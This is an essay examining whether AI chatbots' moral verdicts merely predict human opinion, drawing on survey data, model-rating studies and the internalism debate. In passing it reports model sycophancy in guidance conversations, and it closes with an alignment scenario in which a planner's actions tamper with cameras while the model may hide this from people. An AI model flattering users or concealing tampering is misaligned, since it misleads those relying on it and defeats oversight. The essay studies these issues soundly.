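# Deferring to AI moral verdicts that predict human opinion

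## How a model comes to state what people think is wrong

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer moral questions as readily as questions about cooking or tax. Suppose a person suspects a partner of hiding something and asks a model, "Is it wrong to read my partner's messages in secret?" The model answers yes, mentions trust, and suggests talking to the partner instead. Its "yes" is a moral verdict, a judgment of whether, or how far, an act is right or wrong. Most people would give the same one. In a survey of 4,860 US adults, 70% said it was rarely or never acceptable to look through a partner's phone without the partner's knowledge (Vogels and Anderson, 2020, *Dating and Relationships in the Digital Age*).

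Models learn from text that people wrote, so it is not very surprising that the reply matches the survey. The match doesn't show whether the reply is a judgment of the act or an estimate of what people would say about it, phrased as a judgment. If it is only an estimate, someone who defers to the model may be deferring indirectly to public opinion.

### From text prediction to a verdict

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, outlines how developers train a language model in two main stages. In the first, pre-training, they feed the model a huge collection of text, much of it from the internet. The model predicts the next word, or piece of a word, and whenever a prediction misses, the training procedure slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model. For example, given the fragment "Reading your girlfriend's texts behind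 her back is", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word. After training on enough advice columns, novels and forum arguments, it gives "wrong" a high probability and "delicious" almost none, although nobody has given it a rule about privacy. This stage produces a base model, which continues a text roughly as a human author might have.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of 14 models and found patterns that separate moral concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty much as human readers do. The patterns emerge in pre-training, and later training changes some of them.

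Predicting text differs from opinion prediction, which estimates what a stated group of people would say about an act. Pollsters weight their samples to match the population, but a base model learns what people say about snooping on a partner from whoever chose to write about it online, in whatever proportions their writing appears in the training data.

The second stage is post-training, which shapes how the model answers and what values it expresses. A base model might continue the asker's question with three more questions, as a forum page would. To get direct and helpful replies, developers train the model on sample answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then reward the kinds of output that people prefer. The choice of sample answers seems to matter a good deal. *Value Drifts* (2025), a paper that followed models' stances on topics such as immigration through post-training, found large,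 early shifts during fine-tuning that varied with the set of sample answers. It also found that preference training on a common dataset then changed little.

Post-training can also exaggerate the balance of opinion in its data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mostly answer differently. They trained three base models on mixtures of the two groups' answers, going from all of one to all of the other in steps of 10%. On questions covered in training, the models' direct answers favoured the majority answer more strongly than the mixture did. The effect remained when the researchers measured the probabilities of all answers instead of only the most likely one, but it shrank when the models reasoned before answering. A model trained on answers that split 70–30 can therefore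 favour the majority answer by more than 70–30.

### How researchers measure moral opinion

Psychologists measure moral opinion by writing short scenarios, asking a group of people to rate the act in each one on a numerical scale, and averaging the ratings. A standard set of scenarios, sampled in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), includes a student who copies a classmate's exam answers and a teenage boy who chuckles at an amputee on the subway. Some scales run from harmless to very serious, while others also cover moral acts, for example from -4 for very immoral to +4 for very moral.

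Suppose ten people use that second kind of scale to rate secretly reading a partner's messages, and seven give it -3 while three give it +1. The average is -1.8, which none of them chose. It is a measure of the centre of the group's opinion and doesn't show that they disagreed.

Researchers test a model by giving it the same scenarios and comparing its ratings with the human averages. In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 16 scenarios to start from, then had it rate 464 others taken from five published papers. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the human averages, on a scale from -1 to 1.

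Most studies in the field make this sort of comparison. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them (75%), the researchers scored models against a reference standard, ranging from online crowd workers' labels to experts' judgments. All but one of the 69 papers tested verdicts, and fewer than half also elicited justifications. Only 10 considered whether a verdict fell within the range that reasonable people could accept, whatever the reference answer was. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) calls comparison with human responses the gold standard for such tests. *EvalMORAAL* (2025), which compares models with average answers from two large international survey programmes, calls the survey data "ground truth".

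A mere predictor is a system whose moral verdicts depend only on what people would say. Wherever the reference standard consists of what people said, a good enough mere predictor gets a perfect score. So does a system that weighs the reasons for and against each act and happens to reach the same verdicts, which means these tests can't be used to distinguish the two. Snoswell and colleagues raise a different problem with reference standards. Reasonable people disagree on most complex moral problems, and different methods of combining their judgments give different results, with no agreed way to choose among the methods.

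### What the asker wants, and what the asker takes

Many people ask models personal questions. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic, which makes Claude, sorted about 639,000 conversations by topic. In roughly 6%, users sought guidance on what they should do, and 12% of those conversations were about relationships. Anthropic excluded questions that asked for opinions in general terms, so the asker's question would probably count if it began "Should I" but might not if it began "Is it wrong".

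Moral deference means adopting a moral view because someone or something else holds or states it, rather than because one sees the reasons for it. Someone who asks a model for guidance and leaves the phone alone simply because the model's answer was yes has deferred, but someone who does so because they see the point of the model's remark about trust has not. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI, describes a pattern that looks like deference. Users repeatedly asked whether something was okay or whether they were doing the right thing, answered "I'll do it", and often adopted the model's standards "without independent moral reasoning".

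What the asker defers to depends partly on what the asker wanted to know, and there are at least three possibilities.

Answering "What would most people say?" means predicting opinion, and a poll can settle whether the answer is correct. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) asked models directly what portion of people would probably agree with a given moral rule, with five options from under 1% to over 90%. On looking through a partner's phone, the Pew Research Center (2020) found that 8% of US adults called it always acceptable, 21% sometimes, 28% rarely and 42% never.

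Someone who asks "Is it wrong?" is asking for a moral verdict. The survey helps answer that question only so far as majority opinion is evidence about right and wrong. A person can think the majority is mistaken about phones without contradicting the survey.

"What should I do?" is a request for advice. A good reply depends on facts that no general verdict covers, such as whether the asker is afraid of their partner or could find out in a less intrusive way.

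All three differ from the question of what people actually do. Vogels and Anderson report that 34% of adults with a partner had secretly looked through the partner's phone, including about one in five of those who considered it unacceptable. Models reproduce a gap of this kind. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), researchers described a crime to six models and varied the witness's relationship to the culprit from stranger to close relative. They asked whether it is right to report the crime, whether people report it, and whether "you" report it. For every model, the median rate of yes answers about rightness was above 90%. The predicted rate of actual reporting was much lower, and it fell as the relationship grew closer. Answers to the "you" question stayed near the answers about rightness. The models' verdicts are therefore not forecasts of behaviour, but they could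 still be forecasts of opinion, because the researchers did not ask the models what people would call right.

In everyday use the three requests are hard to tell apart because one sentence, such as "It's wrong to read your partner's messages", can answer all of them. People with a moral opinion usually write "that's wrong" rather than "I hold the opinion that", so a system that predicts their words will output a verdict that isn't marked as a prediction. Someone who wanted advice will read the same sentence as a recommendation not to read the messages.

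In *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues trained Delphi, a model from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, to predict people's ethical judgments, using 1.7 million examples. Many of the situations came from an advice column and a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The developers also rephrased plain descriptions of acts as questions, including "should I" questions, and paired every version of a description with the same judgment. Given "killing a bear", Delphi outputs "It's wrong". The developers presented such outputs as descriptions of moral opinion, but a user who sees only the output would not know that.

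In *A Word on Machine Ethics*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021) objected that a system which gives moral judgments is prescribing, whatever its developers intended. They pointed out that "should" is ambiguous, since a person who asks "should I do my homework?" may have rules, goals or desires in mind. They also argued that nobody could reasonably expect such a system to do more than mimic the population its data came from. The asker may therefore get a reply that is worded as a prescription but only reflects what that population thinks.

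### The argument

If that is what the reply amounts to, a short argument appears to settle how far the asker should trust it.

1. The prediction premise: the model's verdict is a prediction of human opinion.
2. The reliance premise: relying on a prediction of opinion is relying on the people whose opinion it is.
3. The conclusion: so the verdict is exactly as trustworthy as those people.

Deference by proxy means relying on one source only as a stand-in for another, as when someone who cannot read a doctor's handwriting relies on a pharmacist to read it out. On this argument, someone who defers to a model defers to people by proxy. This idea is appealing because it replaces a new and opaque source with a familiar one, and it implies that a model's moral verdicts deserve as much trust as public opinion, and no more.

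The prediction premise contains two claims. The first is that models' verdicts match what people would say, and measurement can show how closely, for which people and on which acts. The second is that nothing else goes into the verdicts, so the model only predicts opinion. Post-training gives some reason to doubt the second claim, because developers can train a model towards answers they choose. So does sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree too readily with the user, because a verdict that shifts towards the user's wishes depends on more than public opinion. Anthropic found sycophancy in 25% of the conversations in which Claude gave guidance on relationships, although a later model halved the rate on a stress test. The second claim also raises a philosophical question, because a person can predict what others will say and judge the act at the same time, and perhaps a model can too.

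The reliance premise could fail even if every prediction were perfect. The adults in the Pew survey gave their views on partners' phones in general. None of them heard about this asker or this partner, so a model can only predict what they would have said. They didn't say it themselves, and they couldn't explain it if the asker pressed them. This raises the questions of whether the link between the prediction and the people is broken, and what the asker loses by consulting the prediction instead of a friend.

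Even if we grant both premises, they don't justify the word "exactly" in the conclusion, which assumes that the model adds no errors of its own. When the model mispredicts public opinion about an act, its verdict may be worse than that opinion or, by luck, better. If it predicted opinion perfectly, we would still need to know how trustworthy "those people" are. A crowd's average opinion may be more reliable than most of its members' opinions if their errors cancel out, but not if most of them make the same mistake. And if millions of people take their verdicts from the same prediction, the opinions it predicts may come to depend on it.

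## How accurately models predict human moral ratings

The prediction premise begins with the testable claim that models' moral verdicts match what people would say. The first results showed a very close match. Later work suggests that the match is close for acts that nearly everyone praises or condemns, but looser when people disagree or when the verdict depends on a detail.

### The 2023 result

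Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's moral ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings, across scenarios ranging from shouting at a waiter to rescuing someone from an oncoming car. Older models had reached 0.79 on a cruder task, predicting whether people would call an act immoral or not. The researchers checked that GPT-3.5 had not simply memorised the scenarios. It also outperformed Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues had trained specifically on moral judgments. In one of the five source datasets, the correlation stayed above 0.93 across genders and age groups.

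Dillion and colleagues describe two kinds of case where GPT-3.5's ratings differed from people's. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. The researchers suggest that both cases involve competing intuitions, such as team loyalty and good sportsmanship, and that models may have trouble with such conflicts.

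They called the result "just one anecdote" and recommended that researchers let model data shift their prior beliefs only slightly. They also suggested why moral ratings might be unusually easy to predict. Most of the variation depends on a few features of the scenario, such as whether someone acted on purpose, whether the act caused damage and whether there was a vulnerable victim. Ordinary words usually indicate these features, so a model that picks up on "lashed", "stole" or "rescued" would already get most of the ranking right without weighing any moral considerations.

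### Why correlation is not agreement

Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. Suppose people give three acts average ratings of -3, -1 and +2, and a model rates them -3.9, -1.3 and +2.6, which is 1.3 times the human average in each case. The correlation is exactly 1, although the model is wrong about all three. It would also be 1 if the model rated every act half a point above the human average. Agreement, or how close the ratings are in value, requires a different measure, such as the average distance between the model's rating and the human one.

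Ratings of -1.8 and -2.3 both indicate that people disapprove of reading a partner's messages, but the difference matters to someone who wants to know how strongly they disapprove.

A high correlation also depends on which acts the researchers chose. Suppose the model's rating of each act is the human average plus an error that has nothing to do with that average. Write s for the standard deviation of the human averages, which is roughly how far a typical act lies from the middle of the set, and e for the standard deviation of the model's errors. The correlation is then

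r = s / √(s² + e²)

In a set that runs from murder to rescuing strangers, the spread of the average human ratings, s, might be 2.5 on the scale from -4 to +4. With errors of 0.8, r is 2.5 / √(6.25 + 0.64), or about 0.95. If the same model is tested only on contested acts whose averages lie close together, with s at 0.8, the correlation drops to 0.8 / √(0.64 + 0.64), or about 0.71. The model's errors are the same size as before, but they are larger relative to the spread of the ratings.

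Those errors matter most for contested acts. If they follow a bell curve, the model will practically never put an act that people rate at -3 on the wrong side of zero, but it will do so about 35% of the time for an act they rate at +0.3. People are unlikely to ask a chatbot about murder, so the acts they do ask about are probably closer to the +0.3 case.

Differences in method may explain some of the conflicting figures in the literature. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares the high correlation between model and human moral ratings reported in 2023 with a study from the same year by Nie and colleagues, who found less than 50% agreement between models and people on whether acts were permissible. The two studies used different measures and scenarios, so both figures could be right.

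### How large the errors are

Matthew Grizzard of Ohio State University led a study, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2025, of how closely models' moral ratings match people's. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), 940 people rated 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The researchers compared the average human ratings with predictions from GPT-4o and text-davinci-003, the version of GPT-3.5 used in Dillion's study. The correlations were again high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from the human ones on 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

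The models also used very few different scores. Across the 60 situations, one model gave nine and the other gave 16, while the human averages took 57 different values. This comparison is a little unfair, because an average over hundreds of people can land almost anywhere and a single answer is usually a round number. Still, with so few scores, the models gave the same score to situations that people rated very differently.

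With 940 raters, even a modest gap would show up clearly, so the count of 52 doesn't measure the size of the gaps. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) give item-by-item figures in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. They took 30 of Dillion's scenarios, put them in a common format and collected new ratings from US participants on a scale from -4 to +4. They also tested four models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and CENTAUR, a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments. On these scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with the human averages at between 0.97 and 0.99.

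The figure for GPT-4o-mini was 0.99, but its ratings differed from the human ones by about 0.9 points on average. The model's rating was more extreme in 29 of the 30 cases. For example, people rated lashing a pony with a whip -1.96, while the model rated it -3.58.

The correlation can be 0.99 despite errors of that size because people rated all 30 acts as clearly good or clearly bad. None of the published averages falls between -1.9 and +2.3. A program that gave one score to all the good acts and another to all the bad ones would also have a correlation of 0.99 with these averages. A near-perfect correlation on this set therefore shows little more than that a model can tell good acts from bad ones. Dillion's full set was more varied, so such a program would do less well there.

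### Exaggerated preferences

Models also overshoot human preferences when they have to choose between two outcomes. The Moral Machine experiment, an online study published in 2018, asked people what a driverless car should do when it cannot avoid killing someone. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) gave 52 models between 5,000 and 50,000 dilemmas of the same kind each, and calculated how much each attribute of the potential victims changed their chance of being spared. People scored about 0.6 for sparing humans over pets, which corresponds to choosing the humans roughly 80% of the time and the pets 20%. GPT-4 scored above 0.9. It also exceeded the human score for sparing women over men (0.4 against 0.1) and pedestrians over passengers (0.5 against 0.1).

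This is roughly what we should expect from a system that predicts the majority's answer. If 80% of people would save the humans, a system that always gives the most common answer will save them 100% of the time. A weak preference in the population can become a strong one in the model, even when the model correctly identifies which option most people favour. Liu and colleagues saw something similar when they trained models on divided survey answers.

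Majority prediction can't explain all the results, however. People slightly favoured sparing the physically fit (0.2) and those of high social status (0.3), while Claude 3 Opus and two other Claude models leaned the other way on both (about -0.5 and -0.3). Perhaps post-training had made them less likely to favour people on such grounds. Preferences also reversed between Gemini releases, with Gemini 1.0 Pro favouring passengers over pedestrians (-0.4) and the Gemini 1.5 Pro series strongly favouring pedestrians (0.7). Public opinion is unlikely to have moved that far between the two releases, so something else must have influenced at least one of the verdicts.

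Some of the reversals in these figures may be artefacts of the test. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* repeated the Moral Machine test with a more balanced set of dilemmas and found that some models were choosing at random on several attributes. In every model tested, small changes to the prompt could shift the preference on at least one attribute.

### Small changes of wording

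In the second half of their experiment, Schröder and colleagues changed a word or two in each of the 30 scenarios, sometimes just a single letter, so that the meaning changed a great deal. They suspected that models had done well on the originals because those scenarios resembled text from training, and that a model would treat similar wording alike even when the meaning differed. They randomly assigned 374 participants to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios, and had the models rate both.

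| Act (original → reworded) | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigned to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → -1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Took a shortcut → ran on the course in a marathon in order to win | -2.51 → 1.22 | -3.80 → -3.90 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | -2.78 → 1.24 | -3.96 → -1.59 |
| Copied a classmate's exam answers → notes about the exam | -2.24 → -1.27 | -3.80 → -2.37 |

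In the first two cases, the model's rating hardly moved, and it rated someone's running in a marathon as morally wrong. In the third, its rating moved in the right direction but not far enough. In the fourth, its rating moved slightly more than people's ratings did, so the model did respond to some changes.

Over all 30 pairs, people's ratings shifted by an average of 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's shifted by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75, Llama's by 1.18 and CENTAUR's by 1.25. On the reworded items, the correlation with human averages fell to 0.46 for GPT-3.5, 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.61 for CENTAUR and 0.64 for Llama. CENTAUR's extra training on psychology experiments made no noticeable difference.

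The range effect again explains part of that fall, because people's average ratings of the reworded acts lie much closer together, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 compared with 2.9 for the originals. But a narrower range does not make a model's errors larger, and GPT-4o-mini's average distance from the human rating roughly tripled, from 0.9 points to 2.8.

The largest errors came from reworded items that were not bizarre, such as those about releasing rightfully convicted prisoners or running in a marathon, so strange wording does not explain them. Some other reworded items are bizarre. One is about closing an elevator door before "an elderly mosquito" could get in, and another is about a man who stops his wife from leaving earth or interacting with aliens. A model might reasonably take such a sentence for a typing error and rate the ordinary version, although the instructions told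 both people and models that strange words were not mistakes. People seem to have occasionally misread items as well. They gave a positive average rating, 1.76, to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", which suggests that some of them read "across".

There is also evidence that models can predict opinion about unfamiliar cases. Chu and colleagues studied the tendency to blame a driverless car more than a human driver for the same accident. They wrote a new crash scenario that was unlikely to be in the training data and gave it to people and to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both models, like the people, judged the driverless car more harshly than the human driver. The scenario was still a typical crash story, whereas Schröder's items were designed so that the typical reading would be wrong.

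Current models may well make these mistakes less often, because Schröder's four models date from 2023 and 2024 and later ones are much better at careful reading. In a more recent test, *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments*, Madur (2026) gave five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, ten pairs of scenarios that differed in wording but not in meaning. Each model gave the same yes-or-no verdict to both versions in nine or ten of the pairs. A good predictor should also revise its verdict when the meaning changes, which is what Schröder tested. Madur's results don't show whether the models can do this, because a model that ignored small changes altogether would also do well on these pairs.

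The five models Madur tested gave unanimous verdicts on 79 of 100 scenarios when they answered without extended reasoning. On the other 21, an average of only 5.4 of the 10 possible pairs of models agreed, which is about what chance would produce. Letting the models reason first raised this to 6.7. Madur collected no human ratings, but two models that give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question can't both match the majority of the same group. So on about a fifth of these scenarios, at least one leading model must have departed from majority opinion, whichever group we choose. Moral philosophers already regard most of the 21 as contested.

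### Context and motives

In real life, moral opinion shifts more often because a detail of the situation changes, such as who would suffer, than because the whole meaning of a sentence does. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, the only way to save hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that took them. They then varied the description. One version spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, another described the victims' suffering vividly, and a third replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family.

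Nearly all the models became more likely to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. In a small survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, people shifted in the same direction. They responded most to family ties (12 points) and least to explicit benefits (8 points), whereas most models responded most to explicit benefits. The models that best matched people on the original dilemmas did not necessarily shift on the same scenarios as people did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people on half of the original dilemmas when answers were sorted into "break the rule", "keep it" and "ambiguous", but its shifts in response to family ties had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with the human shifts across scenarios.

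With at most 20 scenarios, a rank correlation below about 0.45 can't be distinguished from zero, so the ordering of individual models means little. The general point is better supported: a model can correctly predict what people think of an act in the abstract but misjudge how much a detail would change their minds. The asker with the suspicious phone gives many details, and a correlation calculated over fixed scenarios doesn't show how well a model handles them.

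A model can also predict people's moral verdict correctly while missing their related opinions. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) used a scenario about a physician who learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for services never provided. The physician either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. In an earlier study, two groups of 125 and 742 people had rated the physician's character and motives. Five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then rated them too.

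Most of the models reproduced the broad pattern of the character ratings, in which whistleblowers were rated above the physician who stayed silent. In the smaller group, reporting the fraud did not raise people's ratings of the physician's wish to help others (a change of -0.01 on a six-point scale), but it raised every model's rating, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. Reporting also raised people's ratings of the physician's wish to harm a colleague by 0.66 points, while the models' ratings changed little or inconsistently. Someone considering reporting a colleague would correctly learn from these models that people tend to approve, but not that the same people may suspect them of wanting to harm the colleague.

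Llama 3.1 8B's correlation of 0.92 with the human averages in this study is misleading. The model gave the silent physician a character rating of 4.09 and the one who went to the newspaper 4.08, so it missed one of the main contrasts in the scenario. The correlation also rests on only four averages, and Wu and Dreher warn against relying on it.

### Whose average

Every accuracy figure so far compares a model with the average opinion of a particular group. Schröder's raters were Americans recruited through an online platform, and Wu and Dreher used a German dataset. A model that accurately predicts the average opinion in one group may do poorly with another.

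Dillion and colleagues expected models to be most accurate about English speakers in Western countries, who wrote much of the training text. They gave the Hadza of Tanzania as an example of people whose judgments a model could not reproduce, because their culture is missing from that text. They also cited a 2023 study of American public opinion by Santurkar and colleagues, in which most models failed to capture the views of people over 65 and of the highly religious. GPT models leaned towards the views of liberal, highly educated and higher-income people, whereas some base models were closer to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Catholics. This contrast between base models and the rest suggests that post-training can change whose opinion a model predicts. The models in the study are now several generations old, and the results may have changed.

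This is compatible with the correlations above 0.93 across age groups, probably because young and old raters rank ordinary acts in nearly the same order. If two groups' averages correlate closely with each other, any model that matches one will match the other. The result is therefore almost no evidence about the few questions on which the groups differ, which are the ones where it matters whose opinion the model predicts.

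International surveys cover moral questions on which attitudes vary widely between countries, such as abortion, divorce and drinking alcohol. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models' scores with average answers from two of these surveys, one covering 19 topics in 55 countries and the other eight topics in 39. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the survey averages at 0.50 and 0.62. GPT-3.5 did about as well, at 0.54 and 0.57, and several smaller or older models had negative correlations. No model did consistently well across all countries.

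These correlations are much lower than 0.95, even though GPT-4o is newer than the model in Dillion's study. The task is harder because many of the topics are contested and the model has to predict how opinion differs from place to place as well as what people think in general. A correlation of 0.50 means the model's scores account for only a quarter of the variation in the survey averages.

### How much of the disagreement is lost

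A single verdict, like an average, hides how divided a group is. Asking a model the same question many times could reveal that division if its answers vary as people's do. Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested this with 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. To make it harder for models to answer from memory, they had a model rewrite the posts and kept only those it could no longer identify as coming from the forum. Each dilemma had an average of 32 human judgments. The researchers asked each model for the same number and compared the shares of human and model judgments that called the behaviour acceptable.

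The best single models were off by an average of 25 percentage points. They were close when nearly all the commenters agreed. When the commenters split almost evenly, GPT models were off by about 34 points and often settled on one answer, usually "acceptable". If 60% of people call an act acceptable and a model does so every time, it predicts the majority correctly but is still 40 points off. Telling the models to answer as forum members of various ages and genders did not help. Pooling the answers of several different models reduced the average error slightly, to 22 points.

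Models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values mentioned in their explanations, compared with 35.2% for the ten most common in people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Commenters on a Reddit forum are not a representative sample of the public, so the exact percentages may not carry over to other groups, but the models' concentration on a few values is large enough that it probably would.

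Models also lose variation in controlled experiments. Chu and colleagues gave GPT-4 an earlier survey about a crash, and its blame ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.7 on a ten-point scale, compared with 1.6 to 2.1 among the original participants. The gap in blame between machine and human driver was not much larger for GPT-4 than for people (0.7 points against 0.5). But because GPT-4's answers varied so little, the standard measure of effect size, which divides the gap by the spread of answers, was almost four times as large. A researcher who used GPT-4 in place of participants would conclude that nearly everyone shares a bias that is in fact fairly mild.

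A model's single answer also doesn't always match the most popular one. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone intervenes. In an earlier study of bilingual students, 39.2% chose to do nothing, 34% to flip a switch to divert the trolley, and 26.9% to push a man into its path. Both models chose the switch. Anyone who inferred the students' opinion from the models' agreement would have picked an option that about two-thirds of the students did not choose.

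A model that always gives the same verdict may still have information about how much people disagree. It could fail to reproduce the range of human answers when asked "Is this acceptable?" a hundred times, yet estimate reasonably well what share of people would find it acceptable. Russo and colleagues partly recovered the lost variety by giving models sets of values that people tend to raise on the topic, drawn at random in realistic proportions, and asking for a judgment based on each set. This brought the models' answers 64.3% closer to the human ones. The method needs a record of what people said about similar dilemmas, and someone who only asks a chatbot whether it is wrong to read a partner's messages hasn't supplied one.

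## Whether predicting an opinion is making a moral judgment

Even if a model predicted people's moral opinions perfectly, its verdicts could be either reports of those opinions or judgments about the acts themselves. A report that people call an act wrong is correct if they do, but the judgment that it is wrong can be mistaken even when everyone shares it. An anthropologist can correctly report that a community condemns eating pork without condemning it herself.

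### Moral words in inverted commas

In his 1952 book *The Language of Morals*, the philosopher R. M. Hare described an "inverted commas" use of moral words. Someone who calls an act "good" or "wrong" in this way is referring to how other people evaluate it without evaluating it themselves, as if the word were in quotation marks.

Ordinary speakers seem to understand moral words this way fairly often. In *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023) asked English speakers whether sentences such as "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it" make sense. People were about evenly split. When the researchers inserted "that's my opinion" after "wrong", most people said no. The researchers suggest that some people had read "wrong" in the original sentence as society's opinion rather than the speaker's, and that the added phrase ruled out this reading. The samples were small,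 at about 50 people each after exclusions.

A phrase such as "around here" can make a moral claim sound like a description of local opinion, as in "Around here, eating pork is wrong." A chatbot's "It's wrong" usually comes without a clarifying phrase, so the asker has to guess whether it is a moral judgment or a description of opinion.

### Whether a judgment has to motivate

Hare's distinction matters in the dispute over motivational internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgment brings some motivation with it. On this view, if you judge it wrong to read your partner's messages, you are at least slightly inclined not to, though you may still read them out of jealousy. The obvious counterexample is the amoralist, who agrees that an act is wrong and doesn't care. Internalists can reply that the amoralist uses "wrong" in inverted commas. On this reply, the amoralist knows which acts other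 people condemn and calls those acts wrong, but makes no moral judgment.

Externalists think that moral judgment and motivation usually go together but don't have to. David Brink defended this view in his 1989 book *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics*, and argued that the inverted-commas reply doesn't account for every amoralist. We can imagine one who distinguishes what society condemns from what is really wrong and is unmoved by both, and who therefore isn't just alluding to other people's opinions when calling something wrong.

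Michael Smith answered Brink's amoralist in *The Moral Problem*, his 1994 defence of internalism, with a comparison that fits language models rather well. He described a woman, blind from birth, with a device that lets her use colour words as reliably as sighted people do. Her reliability can't settle whether she has fully mastered the word "red", because philosophers disagree about whether mastery also requires being able to see red. Smith argued that an amoralist's reliable use of "wrong" likewise doesn't show that the amoralist makes moral judgments. For the same reason, a correlation of 0.99 with human ratings doesn't show that a language model makes them.

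If internalism is true, a system that predicts opinion but is never motivated to act on its verdicts makes no moral judgments, even if it weighs every relevant reason in reaching them. Smith's version of internalism allows that people can make a moral judgment without being motivated by it if they are irrational in some way, for example because of severe depression. That exception seems unlikely to cover a system that is never motivated by anything.

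If externalism is true, an AI can make a moral judgment without being motivated by it. Whether it makes one depends on whether its verdicts are about acts or about people's opinions of those acts. An AI that only predicts opinions still isn't making moral judgments, because its verdicts are about the opinions.

Some current models do act, so internalists can test whether a model's actions follow its moral verdicts. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, distinguishes analytical competence, the ability to recognise and understand reasons, from practical competence, the disposition to act on them. A model might call a deceptive sale wrong and then, when working as a sales agent, refuse to make it, which would show something that at least functions like motivation. Whether that would satisfy an internalist depends on whether motivation requires feelings.

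### What the verdict depends on

There is also an argument that a mere predictor only reports opinion, and it works on either view of motivation. If most people came to think it was fine to read a partner's messages, although doing so damaged trust as much as ever, a mere predictor's verdict would change to "It's fine". If reading messages instead turned out to cause serious harm that the public hadn't heard about, opinion would stay the same, and so would the mere predictor's verdict, even if someone told it about the harm. A well-informed judgment of the act should stay the same in the first case and change in the second.

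The first case is hard to set up cleanly because opinions can be morally relevant. If couples came to expect that each would read the other's messages, reading them would betray less trust and so might be less wrong.

A more serious objection is that people also learn morality from others' opinions. Someone who grew up in a society that approved of snooping would probably approve of it too. If a verdict is a mere report because it depends on opinion, then most human moral judgments seem to be mere reports too.

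People can learn from others' opinions without continuing to depend on them. A girl whose parents teach her that cruelty to animals is wrong may later conclude that their hunting is cruel, even though they see nothing wrong with it. A system that only predicted her parents' opinions would still output that hunting is fine.

This doesn't help with conformists, whose moral views change whenever those of the people around them do. Their verdicts depend on opinion about as much as a mere predictor's, yet it would be odd to say that they make no moral judgments. A conformist who condemns snooping believes that snooping is wrong and treats popular opinion as the evidence. If the crowd is mistaken, the conformist is mistaken too, whereas a mere predictor that correctly stated the crowd's opinion has made no mistake. So whether a verdict is a report of opinion depends partly on what would make it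 incorrect, as well as on what would make it change.

Language models are trained to match human text and human ratings, but that target doesn't determine how a model meets it, so the training alone doesn't settle whether a model that predicts moral opinions is making moral judgments. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) compare this with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce common errors, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger. They conclude that such predictions wouldn't demonstrate mathematical competence.

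That is true of the output, but the system might need some competence to produce it. The easiest way to predict people's answers to thousands of unfamiliar sums is probably to do the sums and then adjust for common mistakes. Similarly, a system that predicts opinions about unfamiliar acts may have to work out who gets hurt, who consented and what each person intended. It would then have many of the ingredients of a moral judgment, even if it used them only to predict what people would say.

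### Direct translators and human simulators

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, have a similar problem with ordinary facts. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imagined model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show. A planning program uses the predictions to choose actions whose results look good. Some actions would look good only because they tamper with the cameras. The model may have information about the tampering that a person watching the footage lacks, and the problem is how to train the model to report it when asked.

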